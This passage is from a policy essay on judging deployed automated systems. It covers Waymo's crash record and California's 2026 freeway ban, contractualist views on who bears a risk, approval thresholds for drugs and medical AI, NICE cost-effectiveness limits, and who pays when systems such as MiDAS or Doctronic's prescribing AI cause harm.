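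At Penda, experts already approved of most of the red alerts, so a more accurate model would not by itself make clinicians act on them, though a faster one might help. Korom and colleagues say that Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because advice had to arrive before the clinician moved on, and that the clinics can replace the model without redesigning the tool. The Wisconsin risk score is the least informative about current AI, but its trial is still useful evidence that advice may change a judge's decisions very little.

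Better models could make over-trust worse. A radiologist who sees an AI make a mistake once a year, rather than every day, may stop checking its work. Having fewer errors would probably outweigh this in most cases, but a hospital could not assume that its reviewers would still catch the errors that remained.

Google let the model change during its trial in Sierra Leone. Pupils used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the rest, so the trial measured the effect of giving classes whatever version was current. The results cannot show how well either model did on its own, but a tutor whose model changes is closer to what a school buys. A school system could also introduce the tutor in a random selection of classes each year, so that it always had a recent comparison between classes with and without it.

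## Whether a better average excuses a known fault

A system can do well in ordinary use and still have a fault its developer knows about. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways because they kept entering construction zones, even though Waymo reports that they cause far fewer injuries than human drivers do. The taxis still carry passengers on ordinary streets.

### Waymo's record on ordinary streets

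According to Waymo's published safety data, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts are derived from the crash reductions Waymo published. The confidence intervals come from a standard calculation on those counts, which treats the human crash rate as exact.

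| Crashes involving | At the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |

The human crash rates come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties. Waymo's researchers count only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the districts where the company's cars drive most. They also raise the human injury count because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. They don't adjust the counts for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

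In a peer-reviewed study of the service's first 7.1 million miles, summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Waymo's researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes. The company has since driven nearly 40 times as far, and the reduction is about the same.

Researchers outside Waymo have also found large reductions in crashes. Turnbull (2026), in *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, reports a July study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body. The study covered a broader range of crashes and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer than human drivers. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another car 91% less often, and other drivers ran into the back of them 40% less often.

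Insurance claims help answer the objection that Waymo's cars are safer only because they are newer than most. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study in which Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re examined claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for all human drivers and 90% lower than those for people driving recent models, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

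Koopman's warning about changing software is a better objection. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, repeats it in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). More than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026, which helps, but a recent version could still be worse than the one before without this showing in the pooled figure. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars use only city roads that Waymo has already mapped. Both points are reasons not to extend the results to other roads, but neither gives much reason to doubt them on the streets Waymo already serves.

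Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because its cars haven't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. At the national rate, about three people would have died over the same distance. Waymo's three crashes with a serious injury or death could include anywhere from zero to three fatal ones, so these totals can't show that deaths have fallen.

Waymo has also run its software through reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but reconstructions of human crashes can't reveal crashes that only the software would cause.

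### The freeway ban

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, and within a year it had stopped them twice. Most of the dates below come from *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) and *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) describes the summer's software update. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars.

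| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Waymo's cars enter freeway construction zones, and the company pauses freeway trips nationwide |
| June | Waymo files a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents |
| Late July | Waymo starts returning to freeways with updated software |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car in San Francisco tries to pass police vehicles that are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 |
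| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways |
| 17 November | The ban becomes public, and Waymo says it has also paused freeway trips in other states |

The California DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard", a legal term. Its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as an operating condition that creates "a substantial likelihood" of severe injury if the cars keep running unrestricted until the department can finish investigating. The definition doesn't require anyone to have been hurt already, give a figure for "substantial", or compare the cars with human drivers.

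California's deployment rules normally require the DMV to give 30 days' notice before it restricts a permit, but allow it to act at once against an imminent hazard. The company can ask for a hearing, which must follow within 21 days, and the restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV must lift the restriction once the company convinces it that the fault is fixed.

As of 18 November, the DMV had given no timeline for Waymo's return. The company was still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and was providing more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets.

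### Whether the ban contradicts the record

The 95% reduction in serious crashes isn't evidence against the ban, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. The company says it has driven too few freeway miles to include them. A car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything would not appear in the crash figures anyway.

Waymo points out that the incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, but this is weak reassurance. If each car that entered a construction zone had a one-in-five chance of injuring someone, three cars would all get through without injuring anyone about half the time.

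A better defence is that human drivers drive into construction zones too. Nearly 900 people died in crashes in American work zones in 2023, most of them drivers and passengers. The ban could do harm if passengers who can no longer take a freeway trip ride with a more dangerous human driver instead.

Suppose Waymo's cars cause 12 serious injuries on ordinary streets and 8 on freeways, for a total of 20. Human drivers would cause 80 on the same ordinary streets. If human drivers would cause 5 on the same freeway trips, banning Waymo from freeways lowers the total to 17. If they would cause 15, the ban raises it to 27. Waymo's better record on ordinary streets doesn't affect which choice is better, because the ban changes only who drives on freeways.

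The DMV's public statements include no such comparison for freeways, but it had good reasons to act without one. It had already tried a milder approach. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports the DMV's finding that the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier restrictions and corrective measures. The ban does not affect the well-documented benefit on ordinary streets. Waymo also stopped freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order did not apply, which suggests it took the fault seriously.

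Rules that California adopted in April make this kind of limited ban easier. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says they authorise restrictions on things like a company's fleet size, locations and speeds. After the Cruise accident in 2023, by contrast, the state suspended all of the company's driverless permits. The DMV could have imposed an even narrower restriction in November, since the rules also let it limit hours or require a person in the car. Keeping the cars off freeways at night might have protected many road crews, but would not have helped with daytime closures or police stops.

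Other faults are harder to avoid by restricting when or where a system runs. Turnbull mentions reports that Waymo's cars in Atlanta have passed stopped school buses, entered active crime scenes and driven into floodwater. A regulator could keep the cars off the road when school buses are running, which would deny people the service during those hours. But a crime scene can appear on any street at any hour, so the regulator must either accept that fault until the company fixes it or give up the cars' whole benefit.

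### When some people's risk rises

Suppose driverless cars cut a city's yearly deaths among people in cars from 90 to 45, but a fault that nobody can yet fix raises pedestrian deaths from 10 to 15. Total road deaths fall from 100 to 60, so anyone who only counts lives will favour the cars. The cars would also pass the German test of a positive balance of risks.

Some philosophers reject adding up benefits and harms across people. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Under this view, called contractualism, each person's objection counts separately, so small benefits to many people can't outweigh a grave harm to one.

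Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) applies the view to cases where nobody knows who will be harmed. Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine, and compares three vaccines:

- The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg.
- The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full protection and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying.
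- The third fully protects 999,000 children but is certain to fail the other 1,000, whom doctors can identify in advance from their genes.

About 1,000 children would die with either the second or the third vaccine. Frick argues that choosing the second over the first is permissible, because a tiny risk of death is a better prospect for every child than certain paralysis of a leg. On his view, choosing the third over the first would be wrong, because 1,000 children known in advance would die so that the others could avoid a paralyzed leg.

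By this reasoning, the verdict on the cars depends on who the extra pedestrian victims are. The table gives each person's yearly risk, in deaths per million, for three versions of a city of one million people. Total deaths fall from 100 to 60 in all three. In the second and third versions, 250,000 residents never travel by car.

| Who faces the extra pedestrian risk | Person | Risk before | Risk after |
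|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, since all residents walk and use cars equally | Any resident | 100 | 60 |
| All residents, but only some use cars | Car user | 130 | 75 |
| | Person who never uses a car | 10 | 15 |
| Only 10,000 road workers, who also use cars | Road worker | 130 | 570 |
| | Other car user | 130 | 70 |
| | Person who never uses a car | 10 | 10 |

In the first version, everyone is safer and nobody has grounds to object. In the second, a quarter of the city is at greater risk, so a rule against raising anyone's risk would forbid the cars. Frick's approach is less strict because it compares the strongest objections on each side. A person who never uses a car faces an extra risk of 5 in a million, while a ban would deny each car user a reduction of 55 in a million. The car users have the stronger objection, so the cars should be allowed.

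In the third version, the cars would be unacceptable even though they save 40 lives a year overall, because each road worker's risk rises by 440 in a million while any other car user's risk falls by only 60 in a million. Waymo's construction-zone fault resembles this version, since much of the danger falls on the crews who work there.

In *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018), Sune Holm defends a rival form of contractualism that judges a policy by what actually happens to people. Five road workers die if the city allows the cars, and 45 people in cars die if it doesn't. Each of these people has an equally strong objection. Scanlon lets the greater number break such a tie, which would favour allowing the cars in all three versions. But Holm acknowledges that this form of contractualism seems to forbid many valuable activities. Air travel, for example, will eventually kill somebody on the ground,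 and that person's objection to dying outweighs any single passenger's convenience.

Frick's approach has its own difficulty, because its answer can change when people learn more. If researchers found that most of the extra deaths in the second version were of people living near three busy junctions, those residents would have a much stronger objection, even though the cars were no more dangerous than before. This is awkward for a moral theory, but it gives a regulator a good reason to find out who bears the risk.

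Waymo's data show injury crashes down 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists, so the example's conflict between pedestrians and passengers doesn't seem to arise on ordinary streets. But the published breakdown has no category for road workers or emergency crews.

### How safe people say the cars must be

Most people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from self-driving or human-driven cars. They estimated from the answers that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about 99% lower than today's.

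Being four to five times as safe means cutting risk by 75 to 80%. On ordinary streets, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes meets that standard, but even its 95% reduction in serious crashes is below a 99% reduction.

Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan looked for the causes of such demands in three studies with 4,566 participants, reported in *How safe is safe enough?* (2021). They identified two biases that proved hard to overcome: a reluctance to rely on algorithms, and drivers' belief that they are better than average, which Slotkin also blames. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2022, 87% of Americans wanted stricter safety testing for driverless cars than for ordinary ones.

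People's survey answers about tiny risks may not reliably predict what they will do. Waymo's half a million weekly rides show that many people will use a car that is less than 99% safer. But those passengers chose to ride, and their choice is no evidence of whether pedestrians and road workers accept the risk.

A regulator should not simply turn the survey answers into a legal standard. Someone who wants a 99% reduction can decline to ride. Waymo's figures imply that if every city had required that much before letting the company operate, and people had driven the same miles themselves, there would have been about 840 more injury crashes by June 2026. Drivers' inflated opinions of their own skill are a weak justification for those injuries.

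But part of the demand is reasonable. In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose them than when others impose them. Later researchers disputed the figure and showed that other features of a risk, such as how much people dread it, matter too. Still, unlike passengers, road workers have not chosen the risk. Reimer thinks as robotaxis expand, they will have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers.

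A regulator could limit the danger to bystanders more strictly than the danger to passengers and still judge the service as a whole against human driving. California's freeway ban is consistent with that approach. The DMV justified the ban by citing the presence of construction workers, and passengers lost only part of the service.

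## How much benefit is enough

A regulator who thinks a system will probably do more good than harm still has to decide how sure to be before allowing it. A health service must also decide whether the benefit is worth the money. Economists have developed methods for making both decisions, mostly about drugs, and the same methods can be applied to AI.

### Choosing the standard of proof

In the usual drug trial, a drug passes if a useless drug would do as well by chance no more than 2.5% of the time. This threshold is the same for mild and fatal diseases. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) propose replacing the 2.5% with whatever rate does patients the least harm overall.

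Approving a useless drug exposes patients to its side effects, and rejecting a good one leaves them with the disease. The expected harm per patient from a wrong decision is:

(chance the drug is useless × chance a useless drug passes × harm from side effects) + (chance the drug works × chance a working drug fails × harm from the disease)

A more lenient test approves more useless drugs but rejects fewer effective ones. A bigger trial reduces both kinds of mistake, but it exposes more people to a drug that may be useless and makes everyone else wait longer. In the model, the pass mark and trial size are therefore chosen together.

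*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, a 2015 working paper by Montazerhodjat and Lo, scores harm from 0 (none) to 1 (death). Every drug's side effects score 0.07, based on American statistics about injuries from medical treatment. A disease's score depends on how many of its patients die and how badly it disables the rest. The model assumes that half of the drugs entering trials work.

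| Disease | Harm score | Best rate of false approval | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By these estimates, the usual 2.5% is far too strict for the deadliest diseases and slightly too lenient for milder ones.

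Suppose companies test 200 drugs for pancreatic cancer, half of which work, in trials of the size shown. The usual standard would approve about 81 good drugs and 2 or 3 useless ones. The looser standard would approve 99 good drugs and 28 useless ones. Patients would gain 18 good drugs and have to put up with about 25 more useless ones, but the disease is ten times as harmful as the side effects, so the gain is about seven times the loss. (The 27.9% is the share of useless drugs that pass. The share of approved drugs that are useless would be 22%.)

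Running the calculation backwards shows how an existing standard weighs the two kinds of error. In a trial of this size, with an even chance that the drug works, 2.5% is the best rate only if approving a useless drug does nearly five times as much harm per patient as rejecting a good one. That may be true of a sleeping pill, but it is hard to believe of a drug for a cancer that kills most patients within a year.

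### What the critics say

An unnamed FDA official quoted in Pharmalot's *Why the FDA should take more chances on riskier drugs* called the 2015 version "an overly simplistic analysis" and pointed out that the agency already has faster routes for life-threatening diseases. That reply doesn't fully answer Lo's complaint that those routes don't openly change the statistical standard.

The assumption that half of the drugs work is a bigger weakness. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate that if 60% of pancreatic cancer drugs worked, the best rate of false approval would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. By the same formulas, it would fall to about 14% if only 35% worked. People who disagree modestly about a drug's prospects could therefore ask for very different amounts of proof.

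The approval standard may also affect what share of the drugs in trials work. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) considers a company that knows its drug is useless. If the final trials cost $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion, the company makes money on average whenever a useless drug has more than a 5% chance of passing. At 27.9%, its expected return would be $279 million. Companies abandon an estimated 30,000 compounds for every drug that reaches the last stage of testing, so they would have many candidates for this gamble. If they brought those compounds back, far fewer than half of the drugs in trials would work, and the case for the lenient standard would no longer hold.

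Bates and colleagues suggest limiting a useless drug's chance of approval to a quarter of the trial's cost divided by the value of approval, which keeps useless drugs below 25% of approvals. For the $1 billion drug, the limit is 1.25%. This is still more lenient than the FDA's usual requirement of two successful trials, which a useless drug would pass about once in 1,600 attempts. So the incentive argument also supports loosening the standard for typical drugs, though to a limit far below 28%. The argument may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that a useless drug sells as well as a good one, when insurers may refuse to pay for it and injured patients may sue.

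A strict standard can also discourage companies from testing good drugs, especially ones that would earn little. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) counts these untested drugs as mistakes too, in a model where companies choose the size of their trials. In this model, the conventional significance threshold of 0.05 suits a drug with typical revenue in the three markets examined, which gives some support for the convention but not for using it for every drug.

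The incentive problem could be worse for AI. Running a program on stored scans might cost $100,000, and clearance might be worth $20 million. Developers would then profit on average from testing a useless program if it had more than a 0.5% chance of passing. They could also change the program slightly and try again. With a 2.5% chance of passing each time, on fresh data, 28 useless versions would have about an even chance of producing at least one pass. A regulator who wanted to be lenient towards AI for deadly diseases would first have to make developers register every attempt, or require a trial expensive enough to deter them from testing useless programs.

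### What an AI version would need

*Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method to medical devices. The study had FDA staff among its co-authors and funding from the agency and several manufacturers. It used a survey in which heart-failure patients chose between imaginary devices with different risks of death or complications and different gains in survival and physical ability. The researchers used those choices to estimate how much a patient would lose from each kind of wrong decision. For a trial with two groups of 600 patients, the best rate of false approval was 3.2%, close to the usual 2.5%. It could fall below 2.5% for riskier devices or more cautious patients.

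A similar calculation for an AI system would need estimates of:

- how much harm a bad system does to each person, including counterfactual misses and unnecessary tests
- how much each person loses if the regulator refuses a good system, which depends on the care they get without it
- how the people affected weigh those harms against each other
- how likely a system of this kind is to work, judging by earlier ones
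- how many people will use it, and for how long before someone finds a fault or replaces it.

The second item means the same program could have to meet different standards in different places. A hospital with no radiologist at night loses more by refusing a program that reads scans well than a hospital with three radiologists on duty, so it should accept weaker evidence that the program works. The third item is harder to apply to AI that affects bystanders, because a survey of its users would leave them out.

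The chance that the system works is probably the hardest to estimate. Developers rarely publish their failures, and the record of older models is weak evidence about a much more capable one. The regulator could start with a cautious guess and revise it as trials of similar products finish.

### Value for money

A tool that certainly works can still cost too much. Health economists usually begin with the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, which is the extra cost of a treatment divided by the extra quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) it produces, both measured against current care. They compare this ratio with a *cost-effectiveness threshold*, the most a health system will normally pay for one extra QALY.

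Suppose a hospital group uses an AI tool on 10,000 patients. The tool gains 40 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) by catching illnesses earlier, loses 12 through its errors and costs £600,000 more than current care. The net gain is 28 QALYs, so each one costs about £21,400.

Whether that is good value depends on what else the £600,000 would have bought. The net health benefit includes this directly:

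net health benefit = QALYs gained − (extra cost ÷ threshold)

If the health service can produce a QALY elsewhere for £25,000, the £600,000 spent on the tool would have bought 24 QALYs, so the tool's net benefit is 28 − 24 = 4 QALYs. At £15,000 per QALY, the same money would have bought 40, and the net benefit is −12. The tool's users gain 28 QALYs in both cases, but in the second, other patients lose 40 because the money for the tool came from their care.

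Patients whose care suffers because money went to software elsewhere are even harder to identify than the ones a regulator harms by delay. Somebody waits longer for a hip operation or doesn't get a nurse's visit, and nobody connects it with another department's purchase.

### NICE's new threshold

For about two decades, NICE's standard range was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. On 1 December 2025, the government announced that the range would rise to £25,000 to £35,000, and the change took effect in April 2026. The example tool would cost £21,400 per QALY, which is within the old range and below the new one. NICE (2025) expected the higher range to let it recommend three to five more medicines or new uses of medicines a year, on top of about 70.

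The rise was part of a trade deal with the United States. *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, by the health economics research organisation OHE, explains that Britain agreed to spend more on medicines in return for at least three years of tariff-free pharmaceutical exports to America. NICE's chief executive, Samantha Roberts, said the new thresholds "aim to support the life sciences sector and broader economy".

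Ministers needed a new legal power to impose the change. The Department of Health and Social Care argues in *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) that the threshold determines how much of the health budget goes to new treatments, which is a choice for elected politicians. That is reasonable, but three-quarters of the 203 respondents to its consultation opposed freeing NICE from its duty to consult on the resulting changes, and many feared political interference. OHE welcomed a formal process for changing the threshold but asked whether the new figures were based on any evidence.

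The higher range does not cover most AI. It applies to NICE's technology appraisals, which are mainly for medicines, although NICE expects a few devices and digital products to go through them. When the range took effect, NICE was waiting for the government to decide whether to extend it to the programmes that assess most health technology. DERM, the skin-cancer software, has early-use guidance from one of those programmes. A drug that costs £33,000 per QALY could therefore be within the higher range, while software that costs the same per QALY is above the lower range that applies to it.

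OHE wants one threshold for drugs, devices and software. There seems to be little reason to value a patient's extra year of life less because software provided it. But lowering the threshold for drugs could also make it equal to the one for software.

A higher threshold may also benefit sellers more than patients. The example tool gains 28 QALYs, so at a limit of £30,000 per QALY, the company behind it could raise the total extra cost to £840,000 before the tool became poor value. At £35,000, the company could raise that cost to £980,000, and the health service would pay up to £140,000 more for the same 28 QALYs.

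### What the NHS gives up

NICE based its original range on its early committees' judgement, because there was little evidence then on what the NHS could achieve with the same money. Economists at the University of York later tried to measure this by examining how deaths varied with local health spending, then estimating the effect on quality of life. *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) puts the resulting estimate at about £13,000 per QALY. The University of York has also used £15,000, and The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds* reports a range of £5,000 to £15,000.

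If these estimates are right, a product that only just meets NICE's threshold makes the population less healthy. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite research that found a net loss of about 1.25 million QALYs from drugs NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. They also cite an estimate that spending another £1 billion a year on new medicines would displace care worth nearly 120,000 QALYs and lead to about 4,500 extra deaths annually. That is roughly £8,300 per QALY, well below £13,000, so the size of the loss is much less certain than its existence.

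The forecasts for the whole trade deal are larger. The BMJ Group reports that a paper in the BMJ estimates 229,000 excess deaths by 2036, or 291,000 if the effects on social care are included. Karl Claxton, who led the York research, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that by 2033 the deal would have caused more excess deaths than Covid. The government disputes the calculations. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* objects that the total carries over all the uncertainty in the estimate of what the NHS gives up. The forecasts also include the effect of the smaller rebates that drug companies will pay under the deal, so they don't measure the effect of the threshold alone.

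In *Time to emphasise the economics in health economics*, the ABPI, the drug industry's trade body, accepts that money spent on medicines is unavailable for other care but says critics overlook the wider economy. More investment could eventually pay for more healthcare. Ministers may decide that this justifies some loss of health now, but they should then publish an estimate of that loss. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues say nobody in government has made one.

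On a more technical point, *Beyond the Margin*, a conference poster, argues that if managers cut care indiscriminately, the average cost of a QALY across the whole NHS may be a better guide than York's figure, which describes the care gained or lost when the budget changes slightly. That average may be above NICE's new range. But calculating it requires assuming that healthcare produced 40 to 60% of the increase in life expectancy since 1948. York's method at least starts from what happened when local budgets differed, which is closer to a hospital's situation when it buys software.

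A low threshold can favour an AI product that saves money but is slightly less accurate. Suppose a different tool replaces some specialist work, saving £600,000 but losing 28 QALYs through its lower accuracy. At £15,000 per QALY, the savings could buy 40 QALYs elsewhere, a net gain of 12. At £25,000, they could buy only 24, a net loss of 4. So anyone who uses York's estimate to reject the expensive tool should be willing to accept this one, provided that the savings are real. If the specialists just take longer breaks between patients, there is no money to spend elsewhere and nothing offsets the loss of 28 QALYs.

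### Cost-effectiveness studies of medical AI

Published economic studies of medical AI tend to be favourable. El Arab and Al Moosa (2025), in *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, reviewed 19 of them and found several with costs per QALY well below the usual thresholds. But they warn that the benefits may be overstated, because the studies often underreported indirect costs and infrastructure spending, and many assumed the AI's performance would not change.

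Such omissions can easily reverse a result. The table shows the earlier example of the tool used on 10,000 patients, with an invented cost of £20 per patient added for monitoring, updates and staff training.

| What the study counts | Extra cost | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY | Net benefit at £25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The purchase price and the illnesses caught | £600,000 | 40 | £15,000 | +16 |
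| The harm from errors as well | £600,000 | 28 | £21,400 | +4 |
| Monitoring, updates and training as well | £800,000 | 28 | £28,600 | −4 |

A randomized trial that measures patients' health captures the net effect, so a study based on one automatically includes the harm from errors. Studies based on accuracy figures can miss some of that harm because they include only the errors their modellers thought of.

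Many studies fall between the two. Thao and colleagues (2024) analysed an AI that reads electrocardiograms for signs of a weak heart, and estimated that it costs $27,858 per QALY overall and $1,651 in outpatient clinics. They had data from a large randomized trial on how many patients got a diagnosis, but they estimated the QALYs with a model of what the diagnosis would lead to.

The burden of follow-up care can matter more than the price of the software. In 2025, a guideline panel writing in the BMJ considered AI that helps doctors spot polyps during a colonoscopy. It estimated that over ten years the AI would prevent about 11 bowel cancers and 2 deaths per 10,000 people screened, and lead to about 635 more follow-up colonoscopies. The panel made a weak recommendation against routine use. Other doctors could reasonably disagree with that recommendation, but the panel was right to count the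 extra procedures, which would have looked like a success in a comparison of detection rates.

When software is very cheap, the threshold hardly matters. At four cents a patient, Penda's tool in Nairobi would cost $400 for 10,000 patients, so it would be a bargain if they gained even one QALY in total, though they may not gain anything. In 2024, Elvidge and colleagues published CHEERS-AI, a checklist for economic studies of AI that covers matters such as whether the system changes over time. Studies that follow it will at least let readers see which costs are missing.

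### Disability and decisions outside health

Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) can undervalue disabled people's lives. Ten more years of life count as 10 QALYs for someone in full health but only 6 for someone with a lasting disability that scores 0.6. An AI that detects heart attacks would therefore look like worse value in a clinic for disabled patients than in other clinics, even if it saved as many lives there. American law restricts Medicare's use of measures that place a lower value on extending a disabled person's life.

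One remedy is to count every added year equally, whatever the patient's disability, and use quality scores only for improvements in health. This removes the clearest unfairness, but it gives a treatment no credit for making the added years healthier. Isakov and colleagues' method instead uses disability scores to adjust the standard of proof. A more disabling disease justifies a more lenient standard, because patients lose more when a regulator rejects a good drug.

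Outside health, few agencies use QALYs. Transport agencies put a monetary value on preventing a death, based largely on what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used that figure for 2024. Britain's transport department uses a little over £2 million.

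These values are much more generous than NICE's. At £30,000 per QALY, 40 years in full health are worth £1.2 million, and less once later benefits are discounted. An AI that prevents deaths on British roads could therefore win approval at a cost per life saved that would rule out a hospital AI. The road values reflect what people would pay for safety, while NICE's threshold is used to share out a fixed budget. But a government that wanted to save as many lives as possible would move money from the programme with the higher cost per life saved to the one with the lower cost.

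Neither measure suits a system like MiDAS, which wrongly accused thousands of people in Michigan of fraud. An economist could add up the seized wages but would struggle to put a dollar value on the harm of being falsely accused. A welfare agency would do better to decide in advance how many false accusations it will tolerate per thousand claims, and to reject any system that exceeds that limit, however much money it saves.

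## Who pays when a deployed system does harm

In 2022, Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit over MiDAS, the fraud detector that had wrongly accused thousands of people of cheating on unemployment benefits. The people accused had waited seven years or more for the settlement. Taxpayers funded it, not the officials who could have prevented the harm but let the software accuse people without a human check.

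### Why a net benefit is not enough

Economists often call a policy an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full, whether or not they do so. The symptom checker described earlier passes this test easily, since it helps 38 ill people for every 8 it harms. But if nobody compensates the 8, they are left in worse health while other users and the company benefit.

Someone can owe compensation without having done anything wrong. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a crew kept their steamship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the waves drove it against the dock. Minnesota's supreme court agreed that staying was prudent, but made the ship's owner pay $500 for the damage because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. A regulator can likewise decide that releasing an AI system is right and still require the company to compensate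 the people the system harms.

Users who knew the odds and accepted them have a weaker claim to compensation. Users may also have to fund the compensation themselves. At $50,000 for each person harmed, compensating the checker's 8 victims would add $400 to the cost of serving each of its 1,000 users. The average user gains $1,900 worth of health by the same valuation, so the extra $400 would be worth paying, but few people would pay it for a symptom checker.

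### Why makers release too early or too late

Suppose two medical products would each give users $10 million worth of better health but earn the maker only $2 million. One does $4 million of harm, so it should be released, while the other does $12 million and should be withheld. The table shows the maker's profit or loss under three rules.

| Share of the harm the maker pays for | Product that does $4 million of harm | Product that does $12 million of harm | What the maker releases |
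|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$2 million | +$2 million | Both |
| All | −$2 million | −$10 million | Neither |
| 20% | +$1.2 million | −$0.4 million | Only the beneficial one |

Charging the maker for 20% of the harm works because the maker also earns 20% of the benefit. But it leaves victims with 80% of their losses unless somebody else pays the rest, and it gives the maker too little reason to improve the product. A safeguard that cost $500,000 and prevented $1 million of harm would save the maker only $200,000, so a regulator would have to require it.

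A maker that has to pay for all the harm can sometimes raise its price to cover the cost. This is harder when the users are poor, or when many who benefit are not customers, such as pedestrians who avoid injury because a car drives safely.

Fear of liability can drive a good product off the market, even when much of the harm blamed on it has other causes. In the early 1980s, parents sued the American makers of a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Many of the lawsuits blamed the vaccine for permanent brain damage, a link that later research did not support. Two of the three makers stopped selling the vaccine. The third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, according to the US Supreme Court's account in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011).

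### Utah's liability terms

Doctronic, the company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah's pilot, originally left nearly all of the risk with patients. In its terms of service, it claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It also denied that any doctor–patient relationship existed, and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, a patient who renewed five drugs every month would pay $120 in six months, so the cap would be $200. The drugs Doctronic can renew include blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding, and a hospital stay for such bleeding would cost far more than the cap.

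Utah's contract with Doctronic, the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), preserved "any legally available remedy" for patients and third parties. This protected patients less if Doctronic's terms had limited which remedies were available. The contract also made Doctronic responsible for any claims against the two state offices that had approved the pilot.

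Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company presents this insurance as ensuring that the AI is held to the same legal standards as a doctor. But courts decide which standard applies, and liability insurance normally pays only what the company legally owes. Doctronic's original terms waived its liability for malpractice. American courts often refuse to enforce such waivers in medical care, so an injured patient might still have won, but only after a legal fight over the terms.

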